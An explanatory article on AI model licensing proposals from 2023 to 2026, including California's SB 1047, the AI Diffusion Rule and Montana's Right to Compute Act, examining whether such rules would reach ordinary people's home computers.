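# AI model licensing and ordinary users' computing: what licensing proposals would and would not cover

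## What is a license for an AI model?

A license for an AI model is government permission that a developer must obtain before training, releasing or, in a few proposals, possessing the model. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as any in existence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended a licensing scheme to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and other companies, legislators and researchers have since proposed their own versions. Critics often say that such licenses would put ordinary people's computers under government control. Whether they would depends on which acts require a license and who performs them.

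### From training to a home computer

Most current models are neural networks, programs in which many layers of simple processing units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, divide model development into stages, of which the first and most expensive is pre-training. The weights start out as random numbers. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very large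 set of numbers stored in files. Anyone who has those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for computer graphics but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Two kinds come up in the licensing debate. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are made for data centers that train and run large models. Consumer GPUs are made for personal computers and used mainly for games and video, though they can also run and fine-tune smaller AI models. Because the two kinds are closely related, a rule about "chips" can cover very different hardware depending on how it defines the term.

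Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on a computer. Several proposals set a compute threshold, a total number of operations (commonly 10^26 FLOP) above which a rule applies. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The two units are easy to confuse, but they differ as miles differ from miles per hour. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), an otherwise careful critique of thresholds, mistakenly describes the 10^26 in a California bill as operations per second, when the figure was a total.

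Fine-tuning is further training, after pre-training, on smaller, chosen sets of data. Developers do much of this before release, but anyone who has the weights can do more later, usually with a tiny fraction of the original computation. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model, and a case in which the fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000. A hobbyist can't pre-train a frontier model but may well fine-tune a small one at home, so it matters whether a law counts fine-tuning as training.

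A developer can keep a finished model private, offer it through a website or app, let other companies' programs send requests to it, or publish its weights for download. Models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight models. Running a model is called inference. Someone types a question, and a computer uses the finished weights to produce an answer. With ChatGPT, this happens in a data center, and the user's own computer does little more than display the result. An open-weight model can run on the user's machine, so private data never has to leave it. After publishing the weights, the developer can't take them back. Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages, but they can't delete the copies people have already made.

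### Permission, and duties short of permission

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, define a licensing regime as one that authorizes people or companies to do something the law otherwise prohibits. One of their examples is vaccines, which a company cannot legally sell in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. The company must first send the FDA its laboratory and clinical studies, information about the manufacturer and a draft label. The agency reviews these and may inspect the factory. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, find two powers at the core of this kind of approval: the regulator can require tests, and it can refuse permission based on the results. Many rules require tests without giving a regulator the power to refuse permission. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires an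 assessment of whether a high-risk system conforms to standards before it goes into use, but this is different from needing the approval of an agency that can veto it.

Licensing differs from registration in that someone decides whether to grant permission. An owner must register a car before driving it on public roads and may be fined for failing to, but the office that issues the plates doesn't decide whether that person should have a car. A driving examiner can fail an applicant for a license. Guha and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing registration as closer to ticking a box so that the government knows who is doing what, whereas licensing involves review and a decision. Both can be required before the act, so timing alone doesn't distinguish them. The AI registration proposals in their survey largely agree on banning the operation or use of unregistered models, which could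 in principle affect someone who had built nothing.

Reporting duties are similar but usually continue over time. Makers of medical devices, for example, must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. For AI, the best-known American precedent is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked. According to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), the order directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing certain powerful models to report what they were training, who held the weights, how they protected them, and how the models did in safety tests. The companies didn't need the department's consent to go ahead.

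Transparency duties (lawyers often say disclosure) are owed to the public or to the person affected. For example, food makers must list the ingredients on the packet, and lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

Liability applies after harm occurs. A driver doesn't need approval for each trip but may have to pay for the damage after a crash. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, attributes much of the support for licensing to the worry that harms from frontier models could be too severe to leave to liability. *Certified Safe* (2024) adds three practical doubts about liability. Courts would struggle to establish negligence while even experts understand the models so poorly. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the company that owed the damages. A firm that followed industry practice would probably avoid liability, so it would have little reason to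 try anything safer. The paper still leaves room for liability alongside approval.

Recall also happens after release, when a regulator learns that a drug already on sale is dangerous and takes it off the market. If an AI model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can do the equivalent by switching the model off. No equivalent reaches every copy of an open-weight model, which is presumably one reason some proposals require a licensing decision before release.

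The labels are unreliable in practice, so what matters is whether officials can refuse permission before the act takes place. Pesticide "registration" under US law functions as a license because it involves a cost-benefit judgment by the Environmental Protection Agency. Smith describes licensing as a system in which developers "register" with a body that then imposes conditions on them. Officials can end up granting permission even without a licensing law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model in 2026 at the government's request until the administration cleared a wider one.

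By contrast, the software or copyright license that comes with a program or downloaded model is permission from whoever owns the rights in it. Meta's Llama models carry restrictive terms of this sort, which is part of why people in the field typically don't regard them as open source. Those terms are between Meta and the user, and no government has to approve anything.

### Where a rule can attach

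Smith identifies three stages at which a government could require a license: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers used for frontier training, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead issue a single license covering all three stages, or license only deployment and make that license depend on how safely the company had trained the model. Smith is wary of looking only at deployment, because a rival state could steal a model from a poorly secured data center before anyone had applied to release it.

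Bullock and colleagues divide the same subject into hardware, the creation of models and their dissemination. Splitting hardware into chips and the data centers that house them, and adding what people do with a model once they have it, gives five points at which a rule can apply.

| Point of attachment | Who is bound | Could an ordinary user be among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Making or selling chips | Chip makers, dealers and exporters | Mainly as a buyer or reseller, if the rule extends to consumer GPUs |
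| Operating a data center | Cloud companies and other owners of large computing clusters | Only if the rule has no minimum size |
| Training a model | AI developers | Yes, if the rule covers small models or fine-tuning |
| Releasing or serving a model | Developers, hosting sites and companies that offer access | Yes, if sharing a modified copy counts as release |
| Possessing or using a model | Anyone with a copy or with access | Yes |

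At the first of these points, US export controls already require a license for some shipments abroad, and Bullock and colleagues note that the controls cover software and data as well as physical goods. At the other end of the table, a power over people's devices need not be a license. Bullock and colleagues list a provision of the Communications Act of 1934 that lets the government seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including computers, in a national emergency. They think the government is unlikely to use it for AI.

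The point at which a license attaches determines what kind of act it covers, and most proposals then narrow the scope further. They may do so by a property of the model, usually its training compute, or by its use, for example in hiring or policing. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a third approach, in which the rules apply to large companies, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research. A spending test would exclude anyone tinkering at home. A compute threshold also excludes them as long as it stays well above what they can do, but a common criticism, which Ball and Ramakrishnan repeat, is that a fixed threshold covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper. Some schemes license people or firms instead of products. Guha and colleagues mention calls for professional licenses in data science and machine learning, modeled on those for lawyers, which would bind individuals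 regardless of how powerful their computers are.

It is also unclear what exactly a license would cover. Carpenter and Ezell say drug approval works partly because a drug is a particular molecule, so everyone can tell which product the regulator has approved and which firm is answerable for it. They doubt that frontier AI fits this pattern as well, since the product is hard to define and several parties may contribute to it. A model can gain abilities after release through fine-tuning, better instructions or a connection to other software. If a user downloads an approved model and fine-tunes it, a law could treat the result as the same model, as a new one that needs its own license, or as something in between that depends on how much computation the change took. The choice may never matter to people who only run models, but it could determine whether people who modify them and share the results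 need a license.

### Three forms of the claim

The claim that licensing would put ordinary people's computers under government control can mean three things. The literal version is that people would need government permission to own or use a computer. The indirect version is that people would keep their computers but lose the AI models they can run on them, because developers could not get permission to publish the weights or would stop trying. The gradual version is that rules that at first bind only the largest developers would tighten over the years until they covered home computers too.

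## Who says licensing would control people's computers, and on what grounds?

Most people who say licensing would control people's computers are investors, free-market policy analysts or open-source developers, and since 2025 some state legislators have joined them. Few argue that anyone would need a permit for a laptop. They usually make an indirect claim, that licensing would limit who could afford to build or publish a model. The literal claim rests mostly on plans from people who want to stop frontier AI altogether, and a few of those plans would cover privately owned chips.

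### From tracking GPUs to "restricting math"

The best known of these plans appeared in a March 2023 *Time* essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and "track all GPUs sold." The cap would fall over the years because better algorithms would let developers get the same results with less computation. He proposed a moratorium, with no license for developers to apply for. Still, "all GPUs" would include those in gaming computers, and the falling cap is the tightening predicted in the gradual version of the claim.

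Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later accepted a limit on private ownership outright. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the objection with "Yes." Under their proposal, it would be illegal for an individual to own more than, say, eight H100s without monitoring. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect almost no homes, but it is wrong to say that no one has proposed limiting what people may own.

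Two other ideas from 2023 would have made access to hardware conditional. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI, wanted the United States to use Nvidia's powerful chips as a "chokepoint" to force the adoption of AI rules, as Gordon reported in *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'* (2023). *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a forum post from June 2023, described how such restrictions could work. Nvidia already used the license terms of its drivers, the software a computer uses to run its graphics card, to push data center customers toward more expensive products. The post suggested adding a hardware check so that only properly signed drivers would run, and modifying products meant for machine learning. Whoever signed the drivers would then have some power over cards that other people had bought. The post has no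 legal force and was about machine learning hardware, but the mechanism it describes is real.

The critics of 2023 were mostly responding to proposals to license developers, not people's computers. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail or backfire by concentrating power. The title of Infonomena's *A License to Compute Would Concentrate Computation and Speech, Stifling Both* suggests permits for computers, but the harm it describes is also concentration. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the *Washington Examiner* that the regime Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing would "absolutely decimate open source software providers" (R Street Institute, *How Google and Microsoft’s push for regulation could stifle competition*). All three make the indirect claim that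 people would keep their machines but a few large companies would control what ran on them.

Thierer also made an argument closer to the literal version of the claim. He warned that stopping unlicensed developers from training frontier systems would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. A license that binds only a handful of companies could then affect everyone, because the government would have to watch everyone to find violators. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to critics who made the same charge in July 2026 against the chip controls in a proposal called Plan A. The strength of the argument depends on how easily a frontier training run can be hidden. If a run needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, inspectors can watch data centers and ignore homes,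 but Thierer's case would be much stronger if ordinary computers could do the job.

The "banning math" slogan is most closely associated with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI. In 2023 he described AI as "math" and called regulating it "the foundation of a new totalitarianism." In March 2024 he wrote that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips" (both posts are quoted in Hays 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*). In November 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the brain and the whole universe are also just math.

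Amodei's reply shows that calling something math is no reason to leave it unregulated, but it doesn't address the rest of Andreessen's sentence. Rules on AI can restrict software and chips. Whether that matters to an ordinary owner depends on which software and chips a rule covers, which Andreessen doesn't discuss in his posts. The slogan about math may have spread so easily because it applies equally to a pocket calculator and a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

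By the end of 2024, Andreessen was placing more emphasis on concentrated control of AI. In a video from that year, he described an "absolutely horrifying" push by the Biden administration to centralize AI. When the clip resurfaced in March 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded "True", and the post drew nearly 60 million views, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. Here too, the charge was that officials and a few favored companies would control AI, not that people would need permission to own a computer.

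### What opponents said about California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that people on Twitter were saying the bill would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. Alexander supported the bill, so his account is not neutral, but he checks the claims one by one against the bill as it stood that spring.

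SB 1047 was not a licensing bill, because it would not have required developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model. Developers of covered models would have had to protect them from hackers, keep the ability to shut them down, and test whether they could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or do more than $500 million of damage. They would then have certified their own compliance, in some cases under penalty of perjury. The closest thing to a license was a clause barring developers from beginning training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the state could only have challenged their judgment afterward.

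Some opponents took the shutdown duty to be a ban on open-weight models, since developers can't switch off copies on other people's machines. But the duty covered only copies in the developer's possession. Astral Codex Ten admitted that the early wording was a little ambiguous, and reported that the senator's office had confirmed the narrower meaning to the magazine *Asterisk*. The final version limited the duty to models that the developer controlled. Other opponents said that individuals and small startups would no longer be able to afford to tinker with open models. But the company that had trained the original model was responsible for the testing, and people who downloaded the model could retrain or fine-tune it without running tests of their own.

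The early bill left it unclear whether the original developer of a harmless open model would be responsible if someone else spent tens of millions of dollars on further training and made it dangerous. That uncertainty could have discouraged companies from publishing weights, though it put no duty on ordinary users.

People who worried that the rules would gradually tighten had a fair point about an early version of the bill. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also any model that performed about as well, however little computation its training had taken. Training methods improve, so each year developers can reach a given level of performance with less computation. A fixed performance standard would therefore have covered smaller and smaller developers. The bill also didn't specify which benchmarks would be used to compare models.

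Legislators dropped the clause later in 2024. In the version that reached Governor Gavin Newsom, a model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was covered in its own right only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could have changed the operation counts from 2027, but the cost test would have stayed. Because computing gets cheaper, a training run of more than 10^26 operations that cost just over $100 million one year would cost less the next, and would then drop out of the law. The cost test would therefore have exempted some of the people whom cheaper computing brings under a rule with only a compute threshold.

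The bill also required operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s, to check who their customers were. The checks would have affected people who rented enormous amounts of computing, not people using their own computers at home.

The indirect claim is stronger. Astral Codex Ten conceded that if models became able to help build nuclear weapons, the bill would stop companies from publishing their weights, because any user could train the safeguards away. The post argued that this was not much of a problem, since hardly anyone wants a provably dangerous model in circulation. Someone who values open models more highly could accept this reading and still oppose the bill.

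Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing in part that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and left out smaller ones that might prove just as dangerous. People worried about their home computers probably have more reason to worry about that objection than about the bill, because meeting it would mean regulating smaller models too.

### Nvidia and the AI Diffusion Rule

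The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Carvao (2025) summarizes it as a set of global licensing requirements for exporting advanced chips, notably GPUs, and AI model weights. The requirement also applied to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country, as IT-Online noted, so transferring a chip could require a license even after its first sale abroad.

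Ned Finkle, NVIDIA's vice president of government affairs, responded that the administration was trying to "restrict access to mainstream computing applications." He wrote that the rule would control technology worldwide, including what is "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware." A reader could easily take this to mean the government was about to regulate gaming computers.

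The rule's scope and exemptions don't support that claim. It governed exports, so it had no effect on someone in the United States who wanted to buy, own or use a GPU. Companies based in 18 close allies could receive chips largely without restriction. In most other countries, apart from those under US arms embargoes, such as China, a buyer could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without the exporter needing a license. The controls on model weights exempted every open-weight model and covered closed models only if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations.

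Finkle's point about gaming PCs had some basis. The export rules generally left out chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, but they did cover such chips above a set performance level, including Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090. By the measure the rules used, though, an RTX 4090 counted for about a third of an H100, so the small-order exemption allowed each buyer around 5,000 of the cards per year. No gamer would buy that many, but a foreign distributor might, and Nvidia stood to lose business of that size.

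"Mainstream" also seems to have meant different things at different times. In another statement, in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*, Finkle objected to controls on "everyday datacenter" computers, which are ordinary for a cloud company but not for a household. Oracle (2024) had made a similar argument the month before, pointing out that gamers and graphics professionals had relied on GPUs for decades before the export agency took much interest in them. That is true, and it shows that data center chips and gaming chips have a common origin, but not that a rule about one must cover the other. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies would have had to comply.

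### Montana's Right to Compute Act

By then the worry had led to a law. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* traces the movement behind it to earlier campaigns for access to cryptography and for the rights of cryptocurrency users. Steve Cobb, who works for an AI startup and once lived in New Hampshire, launched a website on the subject around the beginning of 2024 and wrote a model policy. He said SB 1047 particularly concerned him. Keith Ammon, a New Hampshire legislator who took up the idea, was reacting largely to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he thought would favor big companies over startups. In Montana the proposal came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank. Tanner Avery of the institute said the proposal was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills that had appeared in the states the year before.

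Two of the triggers were SB 1047 and the executive order, neither of which required anyone to get permission to own or use a computer. Montana's legislators nonetheless adopted the literal version of the claim. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) attributes "far-reaching restrictions" on the private ownership and use of computing to federal and state governments, but gives no example. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on April 17, 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025), and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) confirms that no state had enacted a right-to-compute law before.

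The Montana act's main rule covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources privately "for lawful purposes" and that infringe on citizens' rights to property and free expression. Such actions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest," a kind of test American lawyers call strict scrutiny. The government needs an aim "of the highest order" that it can't achieve by less restrictive means. Most economic regulation needs only a reasonable connection to some legitimate aim.

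The act lists some aims that qualify, including preventing fraud, protecting people (especially minors) from harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances from data centers. The list is open, so a court could accept other aims, and might well accept preventing a catastrophe. The state would still have to show that a license was necessary and that testing or reporting wouldn't be enough.

The Montana Legislature's definitions are very broad. Computational resources include any hardware, software, algorithm, network or platform that helps to process information, in digital, analog or "some other form." This covers both home computers and data centers. Government actions include permits, so if a Montana agency required a license for a person's GPU or a developer's model, the requirement would have to pass the strict test.

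The Montana act gives no protection against federal law. One section states that nothing in the act preempts federal laws, and under the US Constitution a state couldn't override them anyway. Biden's executive order would have applied in Montana as it did elsewhere, and so would a federal license for frontier models. The act is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can amend or repeal. To give the right a firmer basis, the legislature included a finding that it already exists within the property and speech guarantees of Montana's constitution, but the courts decide what that constitution means. The act also sets no penalty and creates no new right to sue.

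The bill even adds one regulation, which requires anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure to develop a risk management policy if the system makes or substantially shapes consequential decisions. The bill's original title referred to "shutdown capabilities" for such systems, but legislators replaced this with the milder requirement.

### Bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, offers a *Right to Compute Act* that matches Montana's law almost word for word but leaves out the requirement for critical infrastructure. As of May 2026, the idea had spread well beyond Montana, but Montana was the only state that Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) listed as having enacted a right-to-compute law.

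A House committee reported an amended version of Ohio's bill on June 10, 2026, eleven months after the bill was introduced, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The full House had not passed it by August, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 392*, and it will lapse if it isn't law when the 2025–2026 legislature ends. The committee's version addresses licensing more directly than Montana's act does. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, state agencies and local governments could not impose a "permit requirement" that restricts anyone's lawful use, development, deployment or possession of a computational resource, unless the requirement passes a similar test. But the bill's definition of a state agency excludes the legislature, so Ohio's lawmakers could still pass a licensing statute the following year.

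New Hampshire legislators have considered two right-to-compute measures. Ammon's constitutional amendment would have been harder to undo than a statute, but the House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, as LegiList's *CACR 6* (2025) records. The second measure was a bill similar to Montana's. New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows in its opening sections that the bill added the state's constitutional right to privacy to the rights of property and expression. The committee backed it 15 to 0, and the House passed it on March 11. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), ALEC's lobbying affiliate, ALEC Action, urged senators to pass it too. The Senate instead sent it to interim study on May 14, according to the docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*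 (2026) lists it as not having become law.

The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) lists bills in South Carolina and Virginia, but not among those moving in late April. South Dakota legislators also considered a bill, and one in Idaho did not get out of committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

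### Protection for individuals, or for data centers?

Supporters present these laws as a safeguard for people and small innovators. Schmauch's *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, a statement from Montana's Senate Republicans, says the act keeps the government from limiting citizens' use of computers without a compelling reason. Barkley and Chinault, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, say the aim is to let researchers and entrepreneurs build and use AI tools without a government "permission slip," and they deny that it is only about large models or technology companies. Thierer told Pluribus News that a right to compute reverses the burden of proof, so that innovators are "innocent until proven guilty." This is a roughly accurate description of the strict test, since the government would have to justify the restriction.

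Critics think the bills will mainly benefit large companies. Gizmodo reported a comparison with right-to-work laws, which supporters also describe in terms of individual freedom, and noted that the bills were appearing just as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI were investing billions in AI infrastructure. Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the Local Solutions Support Center, told Route Fifty that corporate interests wanted to build data centers and sell their products without limits. Zellers said that protecting minors and older people vulnerable to scams were legitimate reasons to regulate access to AI, and also said, "We are not guaranteed access to anything in the world on our computer." Supporters of a right to compute could fairly quote that remark as evidence that their concern has some basis.

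The wording of the laws fits both readings because it makes no distinction by size. Montana's definition protects the use of a resource "by its owner or invitees," whether the owner has a laptop or a warehouse full of servers. The reference to citizens' rights might give a court a reason to treat companies differently, but it doesn't clearly exclude them. The exception for nuisances is evidence against the view that the act only serves to protect data centers, since a town could still act on problems such as noise. Other local limits on data centers would be harder to defend. My best guess is that the practical effect will be closer to the critics' reading, at least in the near term, because states and towns are trying to limit data centers, whereas the supporters' examples of overreach, SB 1047 and Biden's order, didn't restrict home computers.

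Legislators who wanted to protect only individuals could write that limit into the law. Ammon's failed amendment in New Hampshire came closest, with a title that referred to "the right of individuals to use computation resources."

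## What did the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 cover?

The main licensing proposals of 2023 targeted the companies developing the most capable models, and none would have required a permit for a home computer. Most left the exact threshold for others to set. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy published the fullest draft of a licensing law from either year. It would also have required permits to possess the weights of some models, and a form to buy certain chips.

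### Altman and OpenAI

At the Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities," as The Washington Times (2023) reported. He said lawmakers could base the threshold on computing power instead, but he preferred capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities, Altman was reluctant to answer, then suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

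According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away, but he also said that new laws shouldn't hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. A capability threshold could still come to cover cheap models as training methods improve, as could the performance clause in the early drafts of SB 1047.

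It isn't clear that Altman was set on licensing, because his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) refers to licensing or registration, and only licensing would let the government refuse permission. The senators were still enthusiastic. The law firm Pillsbury named Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of a new federal agency for AI.

Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems far more capable than any that existed. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety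 standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily before individual countries made it law.

Under the post's proposal, companies and open-source projects could develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits." OpenAI considered the risks of 2023's models comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the threshold would have exempted every model then in existence, including OpenAI's own.

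The plan relied on tracking computing power and energy use. The three wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime." Thierer made a similar argument, but against licensing rather than a ban.

OpenAI's support for licensing later softened. When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, the emphasis was on keeping ill-considered regulation from slowing down American AI, Fortune (2025) reported. The company's 2026 proposal for a federal framework includes an evaluator that cannot block a model's deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Without that power, the framework isn't a licensing scheme. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests.

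### Microsoft, a research paper and two senators

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a blueprint from May 2023, proposed two kinds of license. Developers would need one for "highly capable" models, and data center operators would need another to host those models. The data center license would depend on the operator's physical security and cybersecurity, among other things. Microsoft wanted to regulate only a small number of models at or near the frontier. It suggested that training compute might help identify them but did not set a threshold. Of the licenses proposed in 2023, only the data center license would cover hardware, and it would bind companies like Microsoft itself.

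The most detailed argument came that July from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. Licensing is only one of the options in the paper, although critics and supporters both tend to remember it as a call for licensing. The paper's three building blocks are a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. To make them comply, a government could give a supervisory authority the power to identify and punish violations, or it could license the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development.

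Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition therefore excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, which Anderljung and colleagues thought other laws should deal with. It includes models that may turn out to be harmless, because nobody can reliably predict which ones will be dangerous. Regulators would have to start with any model that might be, and the paper suggests a very large amount of training compute as an initial way to find them.

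The authors acknowledge that their definition isn't precise enough for a regulation, and they expect its scope to change. Once regulators know which systems are dangerous, they could identify training runs likely to produce the same capabilities "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance." A model could therefore fall behind the frontier and still need a license. This makes sense if the danger lies in what a model can do, since a dangerous capability remains dangerous after a competitor surpasses it. But it also means that the number of developers able to train a model that needs a license would grow, as people who make the gradual claim predict.

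In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify, published a one-page framework for legislation. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could also audit applicants.

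The senators' one-page outline had no compute threshold and no exemption for small developers or open-weight models. Its second category was defined by use, and a facial recognition model can be small enough to train on one good graphics card. The outline could therefore have reached smaller developers than the other 2023 proposals. However, it applied to companies, and it would have needed many definitions before it became a bill.

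| Proposal | What would need a license | Who would hold it | Where the line lay | What was exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Developing and releasing a model | Developers | An unspecified level of capability | Small companies, open-source models and smaller-scale research, in intention |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Efforts toward superintelligence | Developers | An unspecified level of capability or compute | Companies and open-source projects below the line |
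| Microsoft, May 2023 | Highly capable models, and the data centers hosting them | Developers and data center operators | Models at or near the frontier, with compute as a possible measure | The great majority of models |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Deploying a frontier model and potentially developing one, as one option | Developers | Possible severe danger to the public, with very large training compute as a first indicator | Narrow models |
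| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models, and models for high-risk uses | Companies developing them | GPT-4 and facial recognition as examples | Nothing expressly |

Many objections to these proposals had nothing to do with home computers. The most common was that licensing would entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and tests and can wait through months of delay, while a new competitor may not be able to. It also looked suspicious that the market leader was asking for the rules. Supporters usually reply that a high threshold exempts startups, but it does so only until they start to compete at the frontier, which is when the cost of a license would matter most to the incumbents. OpenAI has since written that a federal framework shouldn't entrench incumbents, and that public standards would make power less concentrated because the leading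 laboratories now largely set their own rules. That is reasonable, though OpenAI is one of the incumbents. Other critics doubted that the government could run a licensing system well. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* described Altman's plan as not "ready for prime time." NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, agreed that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks from foundation models, but took this as a reason to build the capacity. Both could be right, since an agency that can't yet judge applications well could learn to, but would probably make bad decisions in the meantime.

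### The definition that caught Llama 2

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made the first serious attempt to turn these ideas into a legal definition. In 2023 it proposed a new federal administration with authority over "frontier AI," which it defined by several criteria. One was the amount of training data, with a cutoff of a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

Critics on an online forum soon pointed out that this would cover Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens and released that July. A search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face returned 3,276 models, most of them modified by other people. One critic read the proposal as requiring government review of each one and allowing officials to withdraw permission for any of them at any time.

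The amount of training data was a poor criterion because it is a weak guide to a model's size. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on the same amount of text as the largest, which has 70 billion. Developers who want a model to run on less computing power often keep it small and compensate by training it on more data. A data threshold is therefore especially likely to cover the models that suit a home computer. A compute threshold would have separated the two versions better, because the larger one took about ten times as many operations to train.

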